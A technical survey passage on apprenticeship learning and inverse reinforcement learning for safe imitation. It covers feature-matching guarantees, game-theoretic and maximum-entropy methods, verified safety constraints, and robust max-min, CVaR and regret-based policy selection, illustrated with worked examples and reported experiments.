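Suppose the final policy's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi$ with $\|w^*\|_2 \le 1$. Then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The equality holds because return is linear in the features. The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The bound doesn't depend on the weights the algorithm found, so it holds for every linear reward with weights of norm at most 1.

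Ho, Gupta and Ermon show in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) that the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations is exactly the largest possible gap in return, which occurs when the reward's weights point along the difference between the vectors. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing more about the reward. The bound also limits how much the learner can outperform the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire remark in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly".

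The algorithm must stop because $\Delta$ is the distance from $\hat\mu_E$ to the nearest mix, and each new policy shrinks this distance by at least a fixed factor until it reaches $\varepsilon$. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}$$

Each round requires solving a whole MDP, so later researchers have tried to make the algorithm faster. Zahavy and colleagues show that a simplified version, which Abbeel and Ng also published, is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general way to minimise a convex function that dates from 1956. They add steps that reduce the weight on unhelpful early policies, so that the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) keeps the rounds but makes each one faster, with a quadratic improvement in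 how the running time depends on the numbers of features and actions. This method needs a quantum computer and does not make the learned policy safer.

### How many demonstrations it takes

The estimate $\hat\mu_E$ contains sampling error. Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over $m$ independent runs is far from the truth. Abbeel and Ng allow $\varepsilon/2$ for this error and $\varepsilon/2$ for imperfect matching. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's return, provided that

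$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a loss of 0.1 per step), the formula gives about 12,000 runs for ten features and 166,000 for 100. Syed and Schapire's analysis replaces the factor $2k$ with 18, which reduces the 166,000 to about 15,000, and they believe the reduction applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too.

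These are worst-case figures. In Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, a handful of demonstrated runs was enough to come close to the demonstrator's performance, while methods that copied actions needed far more.

If the dynamics are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the demonstrations. Their model uses the estimated transitions for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often and sends every other pair to a dead end, so the learner plans to stay where the demonstrator went. This treats missing data cautiously but gives up much of the advantage over copying the demonstrator. The number of runs required by their bound also grows with the cube of the number of states.

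### Walking along an edge

Suppose a robot patrols a raised platform and chooses at each step whether to walk 0, 1 or 2 metres from the edge. The only feature is its distance from the edge. (Abbeel and Ng would halve this distance to fit their range of 0 to 1, but that doesn't affect the example.) The demonstrator always keeps 1 metre away, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted total of the feature is $10 \times 1 = 10$.

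An imitator that spends half its time at 2 metres and half at 0 metres has a total of $5 \times 2 + 5 \times 0 = 10$. This matches the demonstrator's total exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, even though the imitator keeps touching the edge.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce this imitator. Suppose the starting policy always walks on the edge, so its total is 0. The demonstrator's total is higher, so step 3 gives distance a positive weight. The best policy for that reward always walks at 2 metres and has a total of 20. The demonstrator's total of 10 is halfway between 0 and 20, so the algorithm stops and mixes the two policies equally. Nothing in the algorithm favours the 1-metre policy, because no reward proportional to distance makes 1 metre the single best choice.

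If the robot draws one of the two policies at the start of each run, it spends half of its runs entirely on the edge. If it instead follows the single policy given by the formula above, it chooses the edge with probability one half at every step, and its chance of avoiding the edge for twenty steps is less than one in a million. The feature expectations are the same in both cases.

Matching fails here because the harm is not proportional to distance. Standing at 0 metres is dangerous, but 1 metre is as safe as 2. Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that the features capture only approximately. If the approximation is off by at most $e$ in any state, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to $e$. By Syed and Schapire's theorem, this amount is $2e/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the harm is 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. The closest straight line is $0.75 - 0.5d$, where $d$ is the distance in metres,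 and it is off by 0.25 at all three distances. The guarantee then weakens by $2 \times 0.25 \times 10 = 5$, which equals the imitator's total harm.

The remedy is to add a feature equal to 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator's total for this feature is 0 and the imitator's is 5. Because the feature is never negative, an imitator that matched the demonstrator's total exactly would never touch the edge. A match within $\varepsilon$ limits only the expected amount of contact, so it ensures safety only on average.

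Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had a feature of this kind for collisions. In 2004, one of them drove carefully for two minutes without a collision, and the learned policy collided about 0.01% of the time, or roughly one step every 17 minutes at ten steps per second. The method also reproduces reckless driving. When the driver set out to hit other cars and collided 11.7% of the time, the learned policy collided 13.3% of the time.

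### Beating the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire add one piece of knowledge: whether more of each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, the designer can assume that all weights are non-negative and, by choice of scale, that they sum to 1. Learning then becomes a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the weights:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

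where $\psi$ is a mix of policies. The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem the opponent could equally well choose first, and the learner could then reply with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. If $v^*$ is positive, the learner beats the demonstrator by at least $v^*$ whatever the true weights are.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and solves the MDP for them. It then reduces each weight by a factor that depends on how well the policy did on that feature compared with the demonstrator, which shifts emphasis to the features where the learner lags. After many rounds, it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows only with $\log k$.

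Syed and Schapire tested this in 2007 on a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. They recorded one demonstrator who drove slowly and tried to crash, and another who drove fast and ignored collisions.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's rate | Abbeel and Ng's method | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to crash | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
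| Tries to crash | Times off the road per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

All of the improvement comes from knowing the signs. If the designer is unsure and includes both a feature and its negative, $v^*$ becomes zero and the learner goes back to imitating. In this experiment, the game method drove at medium speed without collisions even when it had no demonstrator, so the signs assigned to the features contributed more to safety than the demonstrations did.

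On the platform, knowing that distance is good solves the problem, because the robot then always walks at 2 metres. The problem returns when features compete. Suppose the path is shorter near the edge, and progress per step is 1 at the edge, 0.4 at 1 metre and 0 at 2 metres. If distance is scaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the demonstrator, who walks at 1 metre, averages 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for progress. The best policy in the game averages 0.55 and 0.45, so it beats the demonstrator under every allowed reward, but it does this by spending 45% of its steps at the edge and 55% at 2 metres.

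A linear program solves the same game without the repeated planning. Ho and colleagues credit it to Umar Syed and others in 2008. The opponent's worst choice always includes one that puts all the weight on a single feature, so the learner only has to maximise its smallest advantage, $B$:

$$\max_{x \ge 0,\,B}\ B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \ge B \ \text{ for every } i$$

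The occupancies $x$ must also satisfy the flow equations of the MDP. The program returns a single policy but needs a variable for every state-action pair, which restricts it to small problems.

The formulation lets the designer directly limit how often the learner visits particular states, a safety advantage that Abbeel and Ng had already noticed in 2004. One more line sets the occupancy of the edge to zero. In the example with progress, the best policy under that constraint is the demonstrator's own, which stays 1 metre from the edge at every step.

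### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature expectations. Maximum causal entropy, an approach due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, chooses the most random of them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E$$

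The quantity to maximise measures how unpredictable the actions are, given the state. The algorithm gives each feature a weight $\theta_i$. It finds the best policy for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ plus a bonus for randomness, raises the weight of any feature on which this policy falls short of the demonstrator, lowers the weight of any feature on which the policy exceeds the demonstrator, and repeats. The final weights serve as an estimate of the demonstrator's reward.

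Using causal entropy instead of ordinary entropy is important for safety. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the choice of action. Ordinary entropy, taken over whole runs, also counts the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising ordinary entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, such as walking on a slippery part of the platform.

With distance as the only feature, the most random policy that averages 1 metre picks each of the three distances a third of the time. The robot therefore touches the edge on a third of its steps, on average, and the estimated reward is zero everywhere. Adding a feature for contact would help, but any finite reward weights still give every available action some probability. Gleave and Toyer count this as a strength when modelling people, because the model can treat a person's lapses as random mistakes.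 But a robot that follows the fitted policy will make such mistakes too.

### Adversarial imitation

Ho and colleagues write all these methods in one form:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{c \in C}\ \big[\,\text{expected cost of } \pi - \text{expected cost of the demonstrator}\,\big]$$

The methods differ in the class $C$ of possible costs and in how they carry out the minimisation. Ho and colleagues' algorithm (2016) runs the current policy, finds the cost in $C$ that best separates these runs from the demonstrations, and changes the policy slightly to reduce that cost. It doesn't need to know the dynamics or solve an MDP in each round, and it handled observations with more than 600 continuous features. However, it may stop at a local optimum.

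Adversarial imitation makes $C$ much larger, typically everything a neural network can represent. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, trace this step to work by Ho and Ermon in 2016, which connected imitation with generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to tell real samples from those a second network generates, and the second learns to make them harder to tell apart. Junca and Leiva add that the resulting problem is neither convex for the learner nor concave for its opponent, so little can be proved about whether training will succeed.

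A large class of costs can handle the platform example. A network that can give each distance its own cost will penalise both 0 and 2 metres, because the demonstrator never walks there, so only the 1-metre policy avoids a penalty. The designer no longer has to think of a contact feature. But the network may also penalise a harmless place that is missing from the recordings, and more flexible costs generally require more demonstrations. The learner also improves through trial runs, and the early ones may well reach the edge, so training for a real hazard should be done in a simulator.

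### The scale of the features

Step 5 of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm treats a unit of one feature as equal to a unit of any other. Suppose the robot has one feature for contact with the edge and another for progress, and a single contact is as bad as losing 1,000 steps of progress. Weights with a norm of about 1 are then $-1$ for contact and $0.001$ for progress. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot can get a reward of at most $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$ from progress. A robot that never moves forward can therefore satisfy a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. So can one whose expected contact is 0.1, although that contact reduces its reward by ten times the most it could gain from progress.

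Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, use a two-feature example to show that the ratio of the learner's return to the demonstrator's can fall without limit as the features' scales move apart, even if the feature gap stays at $\varepsilon$. The bound in absolute terms still holds as long as the true weights have norm at most 1, so their conclusion that the guarantee holds only if the designer's scales match the true ones is slightly too strong. But a designer who doesn't know the reward can't check the norm condition or tell whether a given $\varepsilon$ is small.

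Their alternative adjusts the reward weights until a policy that is nearly optimal under those weights chooses the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method on a small grid with five features, measuring the average squared difference between the learned action probabilities and the demonstrator's. When they replaced the features with random combinations of them, the error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while the best version of the new method had an error of practically zero. When they added noise to the features, so that no weights could reproduce the true reward, the errors were 0.247 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 0.016 for the new one. The comparison favours the new method because it minimises this error directly, whereas Abbeel and Ng's is designed to match the demonstrator's return and may do so with different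 actions. The results still show how much a method of this kind can depend on features that a designer has to guess.

### Adding a verified safety requirement

A demonstrator's recorded runs can be safer than the policy that produced them. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) built an 8 by 8 grid in which one move in five went in a random direction. The demonstrator's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 recorded runs avoided those cells. Abbeel and Ng's method learned a policy from these runs that had an 82.6% chance of entering one. The four features measured closeness to the best and worst cells. The learned reward distinguished the goal but gave the unsafe cells nearly the same reward as their neighbours.

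Zhou and Li's repair requires the designer to state a limit, such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 20%". A model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities exactly for a given MDP and policy, tests each new policy. If the policy passes, it joins a list of safe candidates. If it fails, a second program produces a counterexample: a set of paths into unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit. These paths have feature expectations too, $\mu_{\text{cex}}$, and the next weights must separate the safe candidates from them as well as the demonstrator from the candidates:

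$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_{\pi,\,\pi',\,\text{cex}}\ w\cdot\big[\kappa\,(\mu_E - \mu_{\pi}) + (1-\kappa)\,(\mu_{\pi'} - \mu_{\text{cex}})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ range over the safe candidates. With $\kappa = 1$ this is plain matching. The algorithm lowers $\kappa$ after each failure, which gives more weight to avoiding the counterexamples, and resets it to 1 after each success.

The algorithm returns only policies that have passed the check. It needs one safe policy to start from, which can be as simple as standing still. Zhou and Li prove that the result meets the limit and is at least as close to the demonstrator as the starting policy. In the worst case, the algorithm returns the starting policy itself. On the grid, with a limit of 20%, the learned policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5%, it had a 4.2% chance.

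They also tried the method in 2017 on a cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the pole had a large tilt and the cart was far from the centre. None of the 2,000 recorded runs contained an unsafe state.

| Policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
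| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |

Moderate limits reduced performance somewhat, and the strictest cut it by about half. In a second task, a car had to climb out of a valley within 66 steps without speeding near the tops. Plain matching broke the speed rule with probability 69.2% and took 54 steps on average. Limiting that probability to 50% added only one step, but with a limit of 20% the car never reached the top.

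Zhou and Li calculated the probabilities in both tasks from a model they built from sampled data, but they obtained the step counts by running the policies in the simulator. The safety guarantee therefore does not apply if the real dynamics differ from the model. The designer also had to list the unsafe states, because they could not be identified from the demonstrations.

Junca and Leiva (2025) add outside knowledge less rigidly. The designer states a prior belief about the cost of each action in each state. The method then looks for a cost close to that belief and a policy that is optimal for this cost and does at least as well under it as the demonstrator. The demonstrator need not be optimal. If the designer gives the prior no weight, the problem reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning. A prior that assigns a high cost to contact would steer the robot away from the platform's edge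 even if its demonstrator had sometimes touched it, but the prior does not limit how often contact may happen.

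## Choosing a policy that is safe under every reward the demonstrations allow

Matching feature totals gives a learner no guidance about a feature the demonstrator never encountered. Suppose the delivery robot moves from a building without carpet to one with it. The demonstrator's total for carpet is zero, but only because there was no carpet to cross. To decide whether to cross it, the robot needs some estimate of what a step on carpet is worth. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, rather than a single estimate, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across those rewards.

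### Why demonstrations never fix one reward

Many rewards satisfy the inequalities that an optimal demonstrator supplies. Doubling a reward doesn't change how any two policies compare, and neither does adding 1 to the reward of every step, which adds 10 to the return of every policy when $\gamma = 0.9$. The ambiguity about carpet is more serious. Every policy in the first building has a carpet total of zero, so the inequalities don't constrain the weight on carpet at all.

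More data does not help with this. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the set of consistent rewards is unbounded even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. This holds whether the learner assumes that the demonstrator is optimal or makes random mistakes. Many methods pick one reward from the set, such as the widest-margin and maximum-entropy choices described earlier, which Gammelli and colleagues mention. But rewards that fit the demonstrations in the first building can lead to different policies in the second.

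Huang and colleagues instead write down the whole set. The reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, and the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$W = \{\, w \in [-1,1]^k \;:\; w\cdot\mu_E \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every policy } \pi \,\}$$

Each inequality is linear in $w$, so $W$ is a convex region with flat sides. Several demonstrators can contribute inequalities, even from different buildings, as long as the same weights apply in every building.

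The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but a finite MDP doesn't need a separate inequality for each. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use an equivalent form with one extra number $v(s)$ per state. A reward $r$ belongs to the set if some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \ \text{ for all } s,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s \rho(s)\,v(s) \le J(\pi_E) + \varepsilon$$

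The first condition makes $v(s)$ at least as large as the best return achievable from $s$. The second then ensures that no policy beats the demonstrator by more than $\varepsilon$.

The slack $\varepsilon$ is an absolute amount, so its meaning depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the weights are tiny, no policy can beat another by as much as $\varepsilon$, and the demonstrations allow the reward even if it reverses the true ranking of policies. They also allow the zero reward, so no policy can have a worst-case return above zero. If a robot can keep all its feature totals at zero by standing still, then standing still is already optimal. A designer can prevent this by fixing one weight in advance, such as the reward for reaching the goal.

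### The best worst case

The max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

Suppose the demonstrations show that a step on dirt is worth between −0.2 and −0.1. Another terrain never appeared in them, so a step on it is worth anything between −1 and 1. Two paths lead to the same goal. The short one has two dirt steps and one step on the unknown terrain, and the detour has six dirt steps. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

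| Values assumed | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | $2(-0.15) + 0 = -0.3$ | $6(-0.15) = -0.9$ |
| Worst case | $2(-0.2) - 1 = -1.4$ | $6(-0.2) = -1.2$ |

A robot that plans with the midpoints takes the short path, while a max-min robot takes the detour. The max-min robot would cross the unknown terrain if the detour were long enough. For example, a detour of eight dirt steps would have a worst case of −1.6, which is worse than the short path's. The robot's choice also depends heavily on the lower limit of −1, which comes from the designer and not from the demonstrations. If the designer had set the limit at −0.5, the short path's worst case would be −0.9 and the robot would take it.

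If the environment hasn't changed, max-min planning can improve on the demonstrator's worst case by at most $\varepsilon$, because the demonstrator is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy under every reward in $W$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, copying the demonstrator is already a max-min solution.

With some slack, the max-min policy can differ from the one apprenticeship learning produces. Huang and colleagues give an example with two possible rewards and two routes. The demonstrator takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under either. The solution to Syed and Schapire's game is the top route, because the bottom one would do worse than the demonstrator under the first reward. With $\varepsilon = 25$, both rewards are consistent with the demonstration, so the max-min robot takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90, even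 though the demonstrator took the top one. A designer who trusts the demonstrated actions more than the inferred rewards could fix those actions and hedge only in states without demonstrations.

### Computing the policy

Huang and colleagues first solve the problem exactly, as a linear program over feature totals $\mu$ and a guaranteed return $z$:

$$\max\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad z \le w\cdot\mu \ \text{ for every } w\in W, \quad \mu \text{ achievable by some policy}$$

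There are infinitely many constraints, but the ellipsoid method only requires a routine that can find one that a given point violates. The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the solution must lie on one side of a known plane, so the method encloses that half of the ellipsoid in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

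An ordinary MDP solver can serve as the routine. To test whether a weight vector $w$ belongs to $W$, we use the solver to find the best policy for $w$. If it beats the demonstrator by more than $\varepsilon$, that policy gives the violated inequality. Testing whether some policy achieves $\mu$ also reduces to solving MDPs, and the final answer is a mix of the policies found along the way. The method runs in polynomial time if the solver does, but it nests ellipsoid searches inside one another and is slow in practice. For a small MDP with known dynamics, we can instead take the form with $v(s)$ and replace the inner minimisation with its linear-programming dual, which turns the whole problem into one linear program.

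Their second algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game between the agent and an opponent who picks the weights. Syed and Schapire's algorithm keeps a running score for each feature, but here the opponent chooses among the corners of $W$, which may be exponentially many. The second algorithm uses "follow the perturbed leader" to avoid scoring every corner. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of all past weights plus random noise, and the opponent finds the worst weights in $W$ for the sum of all past feature totals plus random noise. The noise stops either player from being too predictable. After $T$ rounds, the agent mixes all its policies equally.

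With probability at least $1-2\xi$, the worst-case return of this mix is below the best possible by at most

$$\frac{k^2\,\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof assumes that a policy's feature totals sum to at most $k$, which holds if the designer first multiplies them by $1-\gamma$. With five features, 5,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.8. If each cell of a grid has exactly one terrain, the rescaled returns lie between −1 and 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible result. The evidence that the algorithm works in reasonable time is therefore empirical. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

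### Experiments with unknown terrain

In their main 2018 experiment, Huang and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain and recorded a demonstrator heading for a goal with a reward of 10. They then computed a max-min policy for a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth terrain. Over 100 runs, the policy never entered the fifth terrain and crossed the other four in roughly the same proportions as the demonstrator. They also tested a baseline that was given the correct rewards for those four and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth. It often crossed the fifth terrain.

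When each terrain has its own feature, the objective itself makes the robot avoid the unfamiliar fifth terrain. The demonstrations don't restrict that terrain's weight, and a policy's total for the terrain is never negative, so the opponent always sets the weight to −1. The robot would behave the same way if the designer had assigned −1 to every unfamiliar terrain. For features that did appear in the demonstrations, max-min planning does more than apply a fixed penalty, because it accounts for every combination of weights that remains possible.

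Avoiding new terrain also requires a feature that distinguishes it from familiar terrain. If a sensor classifies lava as red carpet that the demonstrator crossed freely, every reward in $W$ will score lava as carpet.

When one move in ten went in a random direction, the max-min policy kept further away from the unknown terrain. It still slipped onto it sometimes, but much less often than the baseline did. Here the planner had the correct slip probability. Robust MDPs address uncertainty about the dynamics themselves.

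A second experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with a marked zone on each side of the centre. Each step gave a reward of −2 in the left zone and +2 in the right zone, but the agent didn't know these values. One demonstrator had worked with only the left zone present and kept to the right. Given only this demonstrator, the agent learned to stay in a narrow range between the zones, which avoided the penalty on the left but also missed the reward on the right. When Huang and colleagues added a second demonstrator, who had entered the right zone when only that zone was present, the agent moved further right.

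### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that assuming the worst about everything unfamiliar is often too cautious. A car should slow down or change lanes for an unknown object in the road, but an unfamiliar floor pattern poses little risk to a vacuum cleaner. Their method, BROIL, replaces the set of rewards with a probability distribution over them and lets the designer choose how much weight to give bad outcomes.

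The distribution over rewards comes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards under reward $r$. The method assumes the demonstrator chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. Rewards under which the recorded actions look good therefore become more probable. The method then draws samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from the distribution.

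Let $\psi(\pi, r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Its conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, written $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average of $\psi$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the distribution. With 2,000 equally likely samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average over the 100 worst. BROIL solves

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

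where $R$ is the uncertain reward. The calculation uses another expression for the same average:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a threshold, and the expectation measures how far outcomes fall short of it on average. Since $\psi$ is linear in the occupancies, the problem becomes a linear program, with one extra variable for $\sigma$ and one for each sampled reward. A simpler measure, the value at risk, is the threshold that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest. Brown and colleagues reject it because it doesn't reflect how bad that 5% is, and because optimising it is NP-hard.

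The choice between the two paths shows how the parameters interact. Suppose dirt is fixed at −0.15 and the unknown terrain is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1. The average of the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of its values is then $-\alpha$, so the short path scores $-0.3 - (1-\lambda)\alpha$ and the detour scores −0.9. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the robot takes the short path if $\lambda$ is above about 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes the short path whatever $\lambda$ is, because that path's average over the worse half of outcomes is −0.8, which is still better than the detour's score. Risk has no effect on the choice when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 0$, the method approaches max-min over the sampled rewards as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

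Brown and colleagues (2020) first tested BROIL without demonstrations, using an assumed distribution of costs for an ageing machine. Neglecting the machine had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, the policy never replaced any parts. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so in the middle two. Policies with $\lambda$ between these values gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

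They also built a grid with white and red cells, where a single demonstration crossed only white ones. With $\lambda = 0$, BROIL still took a shortcut through one red cell, because the demonstration left some chance that white cells were costly too, which made a long path over them risky. They changed $\psi$ to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, and this version avoided red cells at $\lambda = 0$ and took shortcuts as $\lambda$ rose. If white cells are costly, the demonstrator's return also falls, so much of that risk cancels, while the risk from red cells remains.

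On this grid, BROIL beat a maximum-entropy method and the linear-programming form of Syed's game on both average and worst-case performance relative to the demonstrator. This is unsurprising, because Brown and colleagues measured performance under the same distribution that BROIL had optimised. If that distribution is wrong, the estimate of risk is wrong too. For a feature missing from the demonstrations, the distribution is just the designer's prior. Also, $\psi$ averages over the randomness of the environment, so a policy can score well and still occasionally enter a hazard. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

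### Making the set smaller

A stricter assumption about the demonstrator, expressed as a lower $\varepsilon$, can also reduce caution by removing rewards from $W$. But it doesn't constrain the weight of a feature that no demonstrator could have encountered. To constrain that weight, someone has to demonstrate in a place that has the feature, as the second cart demonstrator did.

Kim and colleagues work out when adding a demonstrator must help. They normalise rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and each demonstrator $k$ has a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far from optimal they are. Suppose the existing demonstrators visit $n$ state-action pairs, and a new one spends a share $m$ of the time on other pairs. The set of allowed rewards is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below $m/n$.

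One reward consistent with the existing demonstrations gives $1/n$ to each of the $n$ visited pairs and nothing to the others. The existing demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but a new demonstrator who spends a fraction $m$ of the time on other pairs falls short of optimal by $m/n$. If the new demonstrator is known to be closer to optimal than that, this reward is ruled out. With 100 visited pairs and a new demonstrator who spends half the time elsewhere, the limit on the shortfall must be below 0.005. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

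Kim and colleagues also prove that several imperfect demonstrators, if they cover enough alternatives, can together identify rewards under which the unseen optimal policy is nearly optimal. All of these results assume that the declared limits are true. A designer who overrates a demonstrator may exclude the true reward, and a policy chosen for the worst case among the remaining rewards is then not guaranteed to be safe. Adding demonstrators also never rules out a constant reward.

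A prior belief can narrow the choice without more demonstrations. Junca and Leiva tested their method on a shop that orders stock, where the demonstrator kept too little because he overestimated storage costs.

| Source of the estimate | Order cost | Storage cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Demonstrator's beliefs | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Designer's prior | 4 | 2 | 14 |
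| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. Most of the improvement over the demonstrator came from the prior, which was already much closer to the true storage cost. Moving the prior further from the truth increased the error in the learned costs. In a grid where the prior listed only half the obstacles, giving it too much weight made the method miss obstacles that the demonstrations rarely approached. The paper leaves open how to choose this weight.

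Lazzati and Metelli show that a prior meant to be neutral, which gives equal probability to all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others even before any demonstrations. They construct priors without this bias and derive a formula for the average reward consistent with the demonstrations. Since return is linear in the reward, planning with this average gives the best average return. They call averaging a reasonable compromise between optimism and worst-case planning. For safety, it has the same weakness as planning with midpoints, because a terrain equally likely to be worth −1 or 1 averages to zero and counts as harmless. However, their formulation lets the designer add a separate cost limit for known hazards.

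### Regret in place of return

Max-min return can be overcautious because it concentrates on rewards under which every policy does badly. Regret measures how much the robot loses by not having chosen the best policy for the true reward. The version that Lazzati and Metelli describe minimises the largest regret over a bounded set $\mathcal{R}$ of consistent rewards:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big]$$

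The zero reward is not a problem here, because every policy has zero regret under it. But the calculation is generally hard, because it requires maximising a convex function over the set of allowed rewards. Measuring regret relative to a fixed demonstrator, as in BROIL's second version, keeps the problem linear.

Minimising the largest regret selects the short path, whereas max-min selects the detour. The detour earns up to 1.8 less than the short path, with the largest gap when the unknown terrain is worth 1 and dirt is worth −0.2. The short path earns at most 0.6 less than the detour, when the unknown terrain is worth −1 and dirt is worth −0.1. If the robot may randomise, the best policy takes the short path with probability 3/4, which limits the expected regret to 0.45.

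The robot now enters the unknown terrain, even though the possible harm there is the same as before, because regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. That is sensible for a vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor, but if the unknown terrain might be a staircase, the designer has a good reason to accept the longer path.

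## Fixing the action in demonstrated states and hedging elsewhere

A learner that plans for many possible rewards can override a demonstrated action, as the max-min robot did when it chose the bottom route. A designer who trusts the recorded actions may want to prevent this. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (ROIL; Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the demonstrated action in every recorded state and hedges only in the others. "Offline" means that the learner works from a fixed record, although it must also know the dynamics.

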